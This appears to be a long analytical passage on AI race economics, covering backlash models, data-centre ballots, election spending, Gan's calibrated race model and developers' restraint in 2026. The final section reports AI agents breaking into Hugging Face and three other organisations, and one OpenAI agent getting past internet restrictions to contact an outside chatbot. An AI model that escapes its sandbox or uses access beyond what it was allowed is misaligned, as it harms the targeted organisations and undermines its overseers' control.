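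No race model published in 2025 or 2026 appears to apply any of these three theories by including activists, voters or lobbyists as players. Roussel and colleagues note that their model leaves out a ruling party's fight to keep power. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that covers models of AI regulation, lists two open questions: when users' trust would slow a risky race, and how public scandals would change developers' incentives. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on AI and political economy, Agrawal, Gans and colleagues also ask how early regulation affects later lobbying, public opinion and reform. Their volume includes a chapter by Callander on interest groups and regulation, so the economics of lobbying has been applied to AI, though apparently not in race models.

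### Adding a backlash to a race

A backlash can be added to Fudenberg and Koh's stopping race, though they don't model one. The following illustration uses invented numbers and builds on the earlier example, in which both developers stop at a technology level of 9.

In that example, developers stop once the profit growth from their own progress, $0.5/(1+t)$, has fallen to the hazard of 0.05. Now suppose that, while anyone is still advancing, a public backlash also occurs at a rate of 0.05 and permanently wipes out all developers' profits. Continuing now puts future profits at risk in two ways, so developers stop when

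$$\frac{0.5}{1+t} = 0.05 + 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad t = 4.$$

Suppose instead that the backlash leads to a freeze. The government orders every developer to stop where it is, but lets it keep selling its existing models. Let $V$ be the value of a developer's future profits if everyone stops now. If the developer continues for a short time $dt$, its gain is

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{1+t} - 0.05\right)V\,dt.$$

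The 0.05 is the risk of disaster. The freeze adds no term because a frozen developer still has $V$, the same as if it had stopped voluntarily. The gain therefore still reaches zero at $t = 9$, and developers race as far as before unless the freeze arrives first.

A backlash that wipes out profits also wouldn't deter developers if it came at the same rate whether or not they stopped. They would again continue to 9.

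| What the backlash does | Developers stop at | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No backlash | 9 | 36% |
| Wipes out profits, but only while someone is advancing | 4 | 16% |
| Wipes out profits, whether or not anyone is advancing | 9 | 30% |
| Freezes development and leaves existing profits alone | 9 | 30% |

In the last two rows, the danger falls only because the backlash sometimes ends the race before a disaster does. In the second row, it also falls because developers fear the backlash and stop earlier. They do this only if the public threatens profits they already have and they believe that stopping would calm people down.

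A boycott aimed at individual developers could do more. In this example, a developer that knows its rival will never stop would normally never stop either, because the disaster threatens it whether or not it stops. But if a boycott arrived at a rate of 0.05 and ruined only developers that were still advancing, the developer would stop at 9 even if its rival continued, because stopping would protect it from the boycott.

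### Towns that refuse data centres

Developers need data centres to train and run their models, and local voters can sometimes block them. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings before the local government approved large industrial projects. About half of the measures were in Ohio, where more than three quarters of voters in each of the cities of Urbana and Hubbard voted to ban data centres.

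Many of the other measures are much narrower than a ban. Several apply only to data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and others last only 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that one in Kansas prohibits, for the next ten years, data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. State laws often protect projects that already have approval.

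Local refusal of data centres slows the race only if developers run out of good places to build. A developer turned down by one town can try another, which may accept because it wants the tax revenue. An August poll by the news site Heatmap found that 75 percent of people opposed data centres in their own community, but they wouldn't necessarily stop one from being built elsewhere.

Local campaigns against data centres were mostly about electricity, water, noise and land. A developer could satisfy many of these complaints by paying for its own power supply and still have as much computing as before. But the complaints aren't entirely separate from fears about AI, since people in the CBS News poll who thought AI did more harm than good were also the ones who opposed data centres nearby.

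Limits on new data centres can benefit companies that already have them. According to the National Law Review, early market commentary suggests that operating and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable because they face less new competition. This could make a freeze attractive to their owners. In the stopping example, if a compulsory freeze would raise developers' profits by a fifth by keeping newcomers out, and stopping voluntarily would give them no such protection, the possibility of a freeze would be worth $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$ to a developer that continued. Developers would stop when their profit growth fell to 0.04 instead of 0.05, which moves the stopping point from 9 to 11.5.

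### The pause in Texas

A statewide pause can leave out a lot, as it did in Texas. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had welcomed the industry, ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the grid. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, then stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres until the audit was complete.

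The queue for connections held more than 1,800 projects, about 90 percent of them data centres. Together they had asked for 474 gigawatts, roughly five times Texas's record electricity demand. Most would never have been built. According to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026), about 300 large data centres could face delays, and the order didn't cover many others.

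Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium on data centres. Ten days after the vote, Abbott's office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and the agency was issuing permits again by 16 November. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the pause on grid connections had ended, although some news reports said Texas had lifted the whole freeze. ERCOT's full findings were not due until 10 December.

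Builders hurried to get permits before Hinojosa took office in January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*. Some have also decided to generate their own electricity from gas, which reduces their need for the grid. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one of the first permits after the pause went to SpaceX for a \$24 billion data centre. A promised moratorium that spares approved projects can speed up construction at first, because it gives companies a reason to seek approval sooner.

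The timing suggests that Abbott responded to voters while he needed them and cared less once he had lost. But the official explanation, that ERCOT had the information it wanted, could also be true.

### What the election money bought

Two networks spent heavily on AI policy in the midterms. Leading the Future, backed by Brockman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent at least \$54 million. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and received money from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent more than \$63 million by its own count.

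The networks' largest fight was over Bores. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates from federal records that they put \$50.7 million into primaries, including \$21.3 million for or against him. Public First, which backed Bores, spent more on the race than its opponent did, but he lost, so it's hard to attribute the result to money alone.

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, while Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. These results are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. In a later model of elections, Grossman and Helpman distinguish contributions that help a candidate win from contributions that influence what the candidate does in office, and only the second purpose makes sense for a safe seat.

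Campaign spending doesn't always secure the policies its funders want. The Leading the Future network spent more than \$2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose.

By the general election, the AI networks had largely withdrawn from close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that nearly three quarters of the money went to competitive races, but that figure includes cryptocurrency companies, whose main group alone spent \$166 million. The two industries' side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to have a result.

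Some AI money arrived late. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent \$4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about \$224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. Musk had many political aims besides AI, so these Texas losses are weak evidence about AI policy.

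Several winners made data centres central to their campaigns. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers" and won the Senate seat. CBS News (2026) reports that voters who opposed a local data centre favoured Brown, but so did independents, younger voters and people who thought the economy was doing badly. Democrats also did well across the country. The exit polls can't show how many votes Brown gained by campaigning on data centres.

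### Voters against organised interests

The local ballots are the best evidence that public opinion can prevail over industry spending. A campaign group called Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Even if that figure is exaggerated, the industry lost almost everywhere. But public opinion had more influence in these votes than it usually does, because people who would have to live near whatever was built decided a single question, and no legislature could weaken the measure before it became law.

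Federal law is harder to change. A bill has to pass both the House and the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes, and the president can veto it. An industry can stop a bill by winning at any one of these stages. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed to the 60-vote requirement.

General research on American policy also gives mixed results. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) found that when opinion changed substantially, policy usually moved in the same direction, especially on issues that people cared about. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that average citizens had almost no influence after accounting for the views of affluent people and interest groups. Critics replied that ordinary and affluent Americans wanted the same thing on most of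 these questions, which makes their influence hard to separate. The 2014 paper also found that policy changes that 80 percent of the public supported happened less than half the time.

AI may now be closer to meeting the conditions under which public opinion affects policy, because it has become more prominent and the majority against it includes people from both parties. A former adviser to President Biden told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will be much more afraid of voters than of pro-AI spending. An accident could strengthen the pressure from voters, which is one way a lesser disaster could slow a race despite Tan's argument. McGuire expects AI policy to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election and warns that politicians who wait may end up writing a hasty law in a crisis.

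Even if the advocates of regulation won, the pace of development might not change much. The main dispute between the political groups is whether a single federal system should override state AI laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Representative Valerie Foushee, one of the candidates Public First helped most, has promised to regulate chatbots and to demand transparency and technical standards. A developer could comply with all of these rules without slowing the training of its next model.

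## How much the predicted pace changes: one calibrated model

A rule that makes chatbots disclose that they are machines could leave the pace of an AI race unchanged, while a rule that caps AI research could nearly stop the race. Most race models can't be used to compare the sizes of such effects, because each has its own invented numbers and measure of speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan makes a comparison possible by changing one thing at a time in a single model.

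Gan calibrates the model by setting its numbers to reproduce a chosen starting point. In that starting point, three developers race through the last stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of disaster.

### How developers use their computing power

The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, the same stage as in Gan's simulations of a foreign follower. Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research (training stronger models and testing better methods) and safety research. A developer at full speed uses 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Each developer chooses its capability share once and keeps it for the whole race. The safety share stays at 5 percent, so any computing power cut from capability research goes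 to customers.

Research accelerates during the race because computing power doubles every six months and better models help to build their successors. By the end, the same computing power advances capability ten times as fast as at the start. A developer at full speed covers the first half of the distance in about 15 months and the second half in 3. To double its speed at any point, it would have to quadruple the computing it uses for research. Partly for this reason, cutting the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end only from 18 months to 22.1.

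Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, $S$, which makes all later models less dangerous. The hazard at any moment is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

Here $F$ is capability, which rises from 0 to 1 during the race, and $\dot F$ is the rate at which it rises. The term $h(F)$ is the danger from a model of that capability being in use, which adds up month by month. The term $k(F)\,\dot F$ is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet. A year of safety research at the usual share adds 1.03 to $S$, which cuts all later hazard to 36 percent of its previous level.

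### What a month of delay is worth

The cumulative hazard, $H$, is the hazard added up over the whole race, and the chance of disaster is $1-e^{-H}$. At full speed, $H$ is about 1.39, so the chance of disaster is about 75 percent.

Delay has two opposite effects on $H$. Each more powerful model arrives when developers know more about safety, but dangerous models are also in use for longer before the race ends. Gan calls the net reduction in $H$ from one more month the value of a month, $V$. If $T(x)$ is the length of the race when developers use a share $x$ of their computing for capability research, then

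$$V(x) = -\frac{H'(x)}{T'(x)}.$$

At full speed, the extra knowledge lowers $H$ by about 10.8 percentage points a month and the extra exposure raises it by about 2.6. Gan reports the net reduction as 8.3 percent, but it is closer to 8.25. If all three developers delayed by a month, the chance of disaster would therefore fall from 75 to about 73 percent.

The value of a month is lower in slower races, because developers already know a lot about safety by the time they reach dangerous levels. The value is about 5 percent when developers use 11 percent of their computing for capability research, and 0.25 percent when they use 0.06 percent. If nobody learned anything from safety research, $V$ would be negative at every speed, and even developers that acted together would have no reason to slow down.

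### When a developer accepts the delay

Suppose each developer has an ordinary business worth 100 and a one in three chance of winning a prize worth 300 for leading. Each then expects 200 in total. If one developer decides to arrive a month later than the others, it loses in two ways.

A month's delay costs the developer 2.75 percent of its expected profits, for two reasons. It has to wait a month longer for those profits, which costs 0.25 percent at Gan's discount rate of 3 percent a year. It is also less likely to win the prize. Gan sets the contest's sensitivity so that a month's delay cuts the developer's chance from 33.3 to 31.7 percent, and the resulting loss of 5 is 2.5 percent of its expected profits.

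In return, the industry becomes safer. But the developer runs only one of three projects, so its delay lowers the cumulative hazard by only a third of $V$. In symbols, it accepts the delay if

$$\frac{V}{N} \ge r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Here $N$ is the number of developers, $r$ is the monthly discount rate and $\kappa$ is the sensitivity of the contest. The prize's share of the industry's total value, $\pi$, is 300 out of 600 in this example, or 0.5. With $N = 3$, $r = 0.25$ percent and $\kappa = 0.075$, the right side is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or 8.25 percent. Gan calls this the developer's hurdle for one more month of delay. Racing developers settle at 50 percent research because $V$ equals the hurdle there.

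A common rule would delay all three developers together. The cumulative hazard would fall by the full $V$, and no developer's chance of winning the prize would change. Each would lose only the 0.25 percent from waiting, so they would all gain from the delay if $V$ is above 0.25 percent. A racing developer therefore needs a month of delay to add 33 times as much safety as the three would need if they all delayed together.

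Under the common rule that suits the developers best, the race lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 6 percent. The developers use 0.06 percent of their computing power for capability research. But their computing power grows nearly 2,900-fold by the end, so that share then amounts to more computing power than racing developers use for research at the start.

### Contest or hazard externality

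The contest and the hazard externality both raise the hurdle in a race. In the example, the externality comes from the 400 that the other two developers expect and would lose in a disaster. Gan removes each force in turn, then does the same for a world where a full-speed race carries a 25 percent chance of disaster. The table gives the share of computing used for capability research and the chance of disaster. For the less dangerous world, the two middle risks are calculated from the percentages of the gap that Gan reports.

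| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% research, 75% risk | 50% research, 25% risk |
| Contest removed | 0.33% research, 12% risk | 5.2% research, about 10% risk |
| Hazard externality removed | 3.1% research, 33% risk | 3.1% research, about 8% risk |
| Common rule, which removes both | 0.06% research, 6% risk | 0.72% research, 4% risk |

In the more dangerous world, a common rule would lower the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63 points, or 91 percent of that reduction. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

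The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. The racing hurdle of 8.25 percent is the 2.75 percent that a month costs the developer, multiplied by 3 because each developer counts only its own loss. Removing the contest first lowers the hurdle by 7.5 percentage points. If developers already count everyone's losses, removing the contest lowers it by only 2.5 points.

In the less dangerous world, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first, 20 percent if Gan removes it second, and 44 percent on average. The choice of policy therefore depends partly on how dangerous the technology is. Sharing the prize does much more than making developers answerable for the harm they do to one another if a full-speed race has a 75 percent chance of disaster, but slightly less if the chance is 25 percent.

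### The model's cases as political changes

Gan also varies the model in other ways, some of which resemble things a government, a court or the public could do. The second column below interprets the cases this way, since Gan mostly presents them as changes to numbers. Durations marked "about" come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the research share.

| Change in the model | What it could stand for | Capability research | Months | Risk |
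|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Present policies | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | Rules that let customers switch easily to a later model | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Contest twice as decisive | An exclusive state contract for whoever is ahead | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Prize cut by two thirds | A tax on the leader's extra profit | 8% | about 29 | 49% |
| Two developers | A merger | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
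| Four developers | State support for a new competitor | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Each bears all the hazard it adds | Full liability for rivals' losses | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
| 10% of computing for safety | A modest safety standard | 59% | about 17 | 68% |
| 25% of computing for safety | A strict safety standard | 75% | about 16 | 54% |
| One developer slows to 0.06% | A boycott or law that reaches one company | 35% for its rivals | about 20 for its rivals | 57% |
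| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | A national limit with a foreign rival close behind | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule without that limit | A limit that also binds foreign rivals | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Developers respond strongly to the size of the prize and to how decisive the contest is. Making the contest half as decisive lowers the hurdle from 8.25 to 4.5 percent and cuts research by more than four fifths. Cutting the prize by two thirds has the same effect, because it halves $\pi$, the prize's share of industry value, and only the product of $\kappa$ and $\pi$ matters. A tax meant to do this would have to fall on the profit from leading and spare the profit from ordinary business. A tax that took two thirds of both would leave $\pi$ at one half and wouldn't slow developers down. Tax authorities might find it hard to distinguish the two kinds of profit.

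The figures for mergers and new entrants depend on Gan's assumption that, at a given research share, the whole industry is equally dangerous however many developers it contains. If each project instead carried a fixed danger of its own, a merger from three developers to two would lower the hurdle to 7.5 percent rather than 5 percent, though it would also remove one source of danger. New entrants could then make each developer slow down, but in Gan's calculations, which go up to five developers, total risk still rises with each one added.

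Full liability would cut the risk to 33 percent, but no court could collect damages from developers that the disaster had ruined.

Restraint by one developer alone achieves 27 percent of what the same restraint achieves when it binds all three. The two rivals slow down a little because, with one competitor very unlikely to win, each has a nearly even chance of the prize, and a further month's lead adds proportionally less to its expected payoff. Their hurdle falls to about 7.5 percent. Less extreme restraint gives a similar result. If one developer limits itself to 5 percent research, the risk is 65 percent, compared with 40 percent if the limit binds all three. With a smaller prize, rivals could respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

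### What a foreign rival allows

The 12-month limit makes a very large difference to the common rule. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) bases the limit on the time a foreign rival would need to catch up, which the AI Futures Project estimates at about a year, but the model does not include the rival.

Gan's racing model doesn't apply the same limit to the other policies in the table, but it should. Full liability would delay the race by about 19 months, long enough for a foreign rival to take the lead, so it would require some other way of restraining the rival, such as the inspected pause between countries that Gan examines in another paper. The prize tax, the weaker contest and the merger would each delay the race by 10 to 12 months, which is within the limit. They lower the risk to roughly 50 percent, almost as far as the common rule does.

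A better-designed common rule could achieve more in the same time. The 47 percent figure is for developers that keep the same research share throughout. Gan's *Risk Ceilings* models a single developer that first puts all its computing into safety research and then repeats the full-speed path. If it starts that path a year late, its computing has grown enough that the path takes only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This leaves a risk of only 8 percent, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than in the main scenario. But customers get nothing for at least the first two years, and no company could survive that without public money.

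### Why more safety work speeds up the race

In the table, developers required to do more safety research also do more capability research. When a regulator raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, safety knowledge grows about 1.6 times as fast. Each later model is then less dangerous, so a month of delay removes less hazard. The value of a month's delay falls below 8.25 percent while the hurdle stays the same, so developers speed up.

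Gan's formulas imply that the strict standard would have lowered the risk from 75 to about 46 percent if developers had kept capability research at 50 percent. Because they race faster, the risk falls only to 54 percent. Similarly, if each month of safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall to 63 percent at the same pace, but developers raise their capability research share to 61 percent and the risk falls only to 66 percent. For larger improvements too, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk. This effect is milder than in the model of Stafford and colleagues, where better safety research can make a race more dangerous.

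The model probably overstates how much developers would speed up under the strict standard. In the model, they put 25 percent of their computing into safety and 75 percent into capability research, with none left to serve customers. They can do this only because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoffs. Real developers need that revenue to pay for their computing.

A rule could prevent the faster race by fixing the shares of computing that go to capability research and to safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) holds capability research at 50 percent and takes the extra safety computing from customers. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent then lowers the risk to 58 percent without any delay. A rule that starts with more than a third of computing in safety and reduces it later lowers the risk to 51 percent with the same loss to customers,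 because early safety knowledge protects against more of the later danger.

### If developers published everything

If every developer had to publish each advance in capability immediately, all of them would work from the same knowledge, and each one's research would move everyone forward equally. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear.

The hazard externality would also disappear, because the benefit of a developer's research would spread across the industry in the same proportion as the danger. The developer would therefore weigh the two as a planner for the whole industry would. In the model, average research falls to 0.06 percent of computing, the same as under the common rule.

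The result requires complete and immediate publication. If a developer could publish a few months late, it would have a head start of that length, and part of the contest would return. It could also do research in secret. Foreign rivals could read what domestic developers published, which would shorten the year available to a national regulator. Since Gan interprets the disaster as AI escaping human control, the model excludes the risk of criminals or terrorists using the published methods.

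AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) uses a related idea for a narrower purpose. It proposes that companies spend perhaps 70 percent of their computing on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, and publish the code and results of the safety research. A regulator would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. But a company that disguised capability research as safety research would have little reason to do so, because it would pay for all the work and share the benefit with all its competitors.

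### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The six were the chief executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

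The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of checks:

- Internal controls will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They must also stop models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team will make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
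- An independent auditor or evaluator will assess the controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord states that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." It contains no penalties and nothing about how fast companies may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding" but also described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

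Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race. It leaves each developer free to choose its research share, so the hurdle remains 8.25 percent. The Accord's audits might lead companies to do more or better safety work. That would lower the risk, but developers would respond by going faster, as with the safety standard. Adding a voluntary promise about speed wouldn't help much either, because every developer would gain by breaking it. Even if the four layers were compulsory, each company would still choose its own pace.

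This conclusion assumes that the audits don't affect the contest or the prize. They could if customers abandoned a developer that failed an audit, because arriving first would then be a less reliable way to win. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so customers may never see them. Auditors could also slow a developer directly if they had the power to block a release, but under the Accord they only assess the controls.

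The regular meetings might matter more than the audits if the companies used them to agree on a common pace, but competition law could block such an agreement. Gan notes that American guidance allows some joint work on standards after its effects on competition are weighed, and argues that the law should treat agreements on safety or research pace differently from agreements on prices. Gan's comparison also assumes that the Accord wouldn't change the prospects for legislation. If the Accord convinced Congress that the industry could police itself, a binding common rule would become less likely and the race could last longer.

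### How much depends on the scenario

The main inputs come from a thought experiment by the AI Futures Project, which gives the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the three companies "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. It also guesses that a government cap on risk could reduce the risk to around 40 percent. Gan uses this guess to set how productive safety research is, but attributes the reduction to a 12-month pause rather than a cap.

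Nobody has measured that productivity. If it were three quarters of Gan's value, racing developers would put 95 percent of their computing into capability research, and the chance of disaster would be 89 percent. The length of the race is also uncertain. Gan cites median forecasts from 9 to 18 months. If a full-speed race takes less than about 13 months, developers don't settle at 50 percent research, however strong the contest is. If the contest is as strong as in the main scenario, these shorter races push research to its 95 percent limit.

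The 69 months under a common rule depend on developers being patient. If they discounted profits at 9 percent a year instead of 3, the best common rule for them would last 55 months and leave a risk of 12 percent. The 69 months also depend on computing power continuing to double every six months while almost none of it goes into better models. Investors might not fund that growth, in which case capability would advance even more slowly.

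The assumed research share is easier to compare with evidence. In *Safety Research*, Gan collects estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 percent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, though that includes free users and some safety work. So the assumed 50 percent may be too low. This matters little for the main result. When Gan fits the contest to a share of 25 or 75 percent and removes it first, it still accounts for 90 to 92 percent of the gap.

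The model omits revenue, which could bias its results in either direction. A developer that slows its research can serve more customers today, which would reduce its losses from delay, but better AI models would attract more customers later, which would increase those losses. The model probably understates cooperation because it fixes each developer's research share. A developer that chooses its speed once can't promise to stay slow only while its rivals do, and such conditional promises are how developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model sometimes manage to hold back.

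Gan's most important assumption may be that developers know the risk in the scenario, in which case they would slow down if delay removed enough of it. But surveys of AI researchers give a median of only 5 to 10 percent for an extremely bad outcome. Developers who put the risk of a full-speed race at 10 percent would think a month of delay worth only 0.63 percent. That is below the 0.75 percent hurdle they would face without any contest, so they would use more than half their computing for research even if leading brought no prize. Convincing them of the danger could then slow them down a great deal, while sharing the prize would have little effect.

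### Counting politics twice

Gan infers how much the contest rewards an early arrival rather than measuring it. At 50 percent research, the value of a month is 8.25 percent, of which waiting costs and the hazard externality account for 0.75 points. Gan attributes the other 7.5 points to the contest because nothing else in the model could explain them.

Real developers have other reasons for the speed they choose. Officials may urge them to stay ahead of China, or may help them get electricity. Employees, customers and the threat of new laws may slow them down. If 50 percent fairly describes how developers behave now, it already reflects all these pressures, and so does the 7.5.

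If government encouragement accounts for 2 of the 7.5 points and the commercial contest for the other 5.5, adding 2 more points to Gan's model for politics would count the encouragement twice. Developers already had that encouragement when they were at 50 percent research. Counting it again would raise the hurdle to 10.25 percent, and the model would predict 95 percent research and an 81 percent chance of disaster.

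The mistake also leads to an underestimate of the risk that would remain if a policy shared the prize. Removing the commercial contest in this way would leave a hurdle of 2.75 percent, the original 0.75 plus the 2 points of encouragement. Research would fall to 3.1 percent, compared with 0.33 percent in Gan's calculation without the contest. The risk would fall to 33 percent, almost three times Gan's 12 percent.

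Pressure in the other direction, such as fear of a public backlash, causes the opposite error. If that fear already takes 2 points off the hurdle, the commercial contest is worth 9.5 points. Subtracting the 2 points again would lower the hurdle to 6.25 percent and give the wrong prediction that developers would cut their research to between 11 and 25 percent. They would stay at 50 percent, and if the fear faded, they would speed up to the limit of 95 percent.

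To avoid this, a modeller would need to measure the commercial contest separately from developers' speed. Under Gan's fitted value, a developer a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. The modeller could test that with data on how often customers stay with an early leader, then add political pressures one at a time. Without such data, the model is more reliable for policies that developers didn't expect. If they already thought a windfall tax had an even chance of becoming law, their present speed would already reflect part of its effect, and passing it would slow them by less than the figure in the table.

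## What developers and governments did in 2025 and 2026

The events of 2025 and 2026 provide a rough test of race models that include only developers. These models predict that no developer will hold back alone for long, because its rivals would take the prize, but that developers will support a rule that binds all of them. In Armstrong's model, developers also put less effort into safety as their rivals catch up.

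A short pause is consistent with these predictions. In Gan's calibrated model, racing developers settle at the speed where another month's delay would cost them 2.75 percent of expected profits and gain them the same amount by lowering the chance of disaster. A delay of a few weeks therefore has almost no net cost, provided the developer thinks the race is as dangerous as the model assumes. If a developer put the chance of disaster in a full-speed race at 10 percent, it would gain only about 0.2 percent from a month's delay, so a six-week delay would leave it nearly 4 percent worse off. Longer delays are harder to explain because each further month adds less safety.

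Most of the restraint that needs explaining came in 2026, but experts were already worried about the race in 2025. Late in 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts rated competition among developers and states as one of the five most severe. They put its chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths or \$100 billion in losses, at 16.6 percent within five years if nobody took new precautions. With practical precautions, they put the chance at 10 percent or less, so they seem to have thought that policy could make a difference.

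### A pledge that depends on the lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

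The new policy resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong's model, where the leader takes precautions only as far as its lead allows. But a company that cared only about safety might have made the same change if it expected a less careful rival to take the lead, so the policy's wording doesn't show which motive the company had.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, cites a statement by Dario Amodei that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June that year, and probably lost much of a lead of several months by doing so. This is consistent with the new policy, since a developer several months ahead has a lead to give up. But delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow research, because a developer can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

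### Pauses after agents broke out

The summer's pauses followed security failures involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

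Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to outside hacking tests and a several-week pause in its riskier reinforcement learning.

On 19 August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed "sort of paused" without any formal agreement. He compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake. The comparison soon stopped fitting, because OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, Anthropic released a new model on 1 September, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

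In another escape, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI responded with its broadest pause, suspending training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after the company had used teams of agents to look for ways to escape and fixed the weaknesses they found.

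| Developer | What it stopped | When, in 2026 | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June | Anthropic released the model |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks in summer | Training resumed, with the largest run restarting on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks in summer | Anthropic described it as a temporary pause |
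| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its best models | From 20 September | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November | Planned to end in January at the earliest |

The timing of OpenAI's September pause best supports the explanation that OpenAI stopped because it was itself exposed to an incident. The 11 days before 1 October began on the day of the escape. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer, which may have added to the pressure. Either way, OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop, because an agent that breaks out can damage the developer's own systems and harm people who might sue. Race models predict restraint when the danger falls mainly on the developer that causes it.

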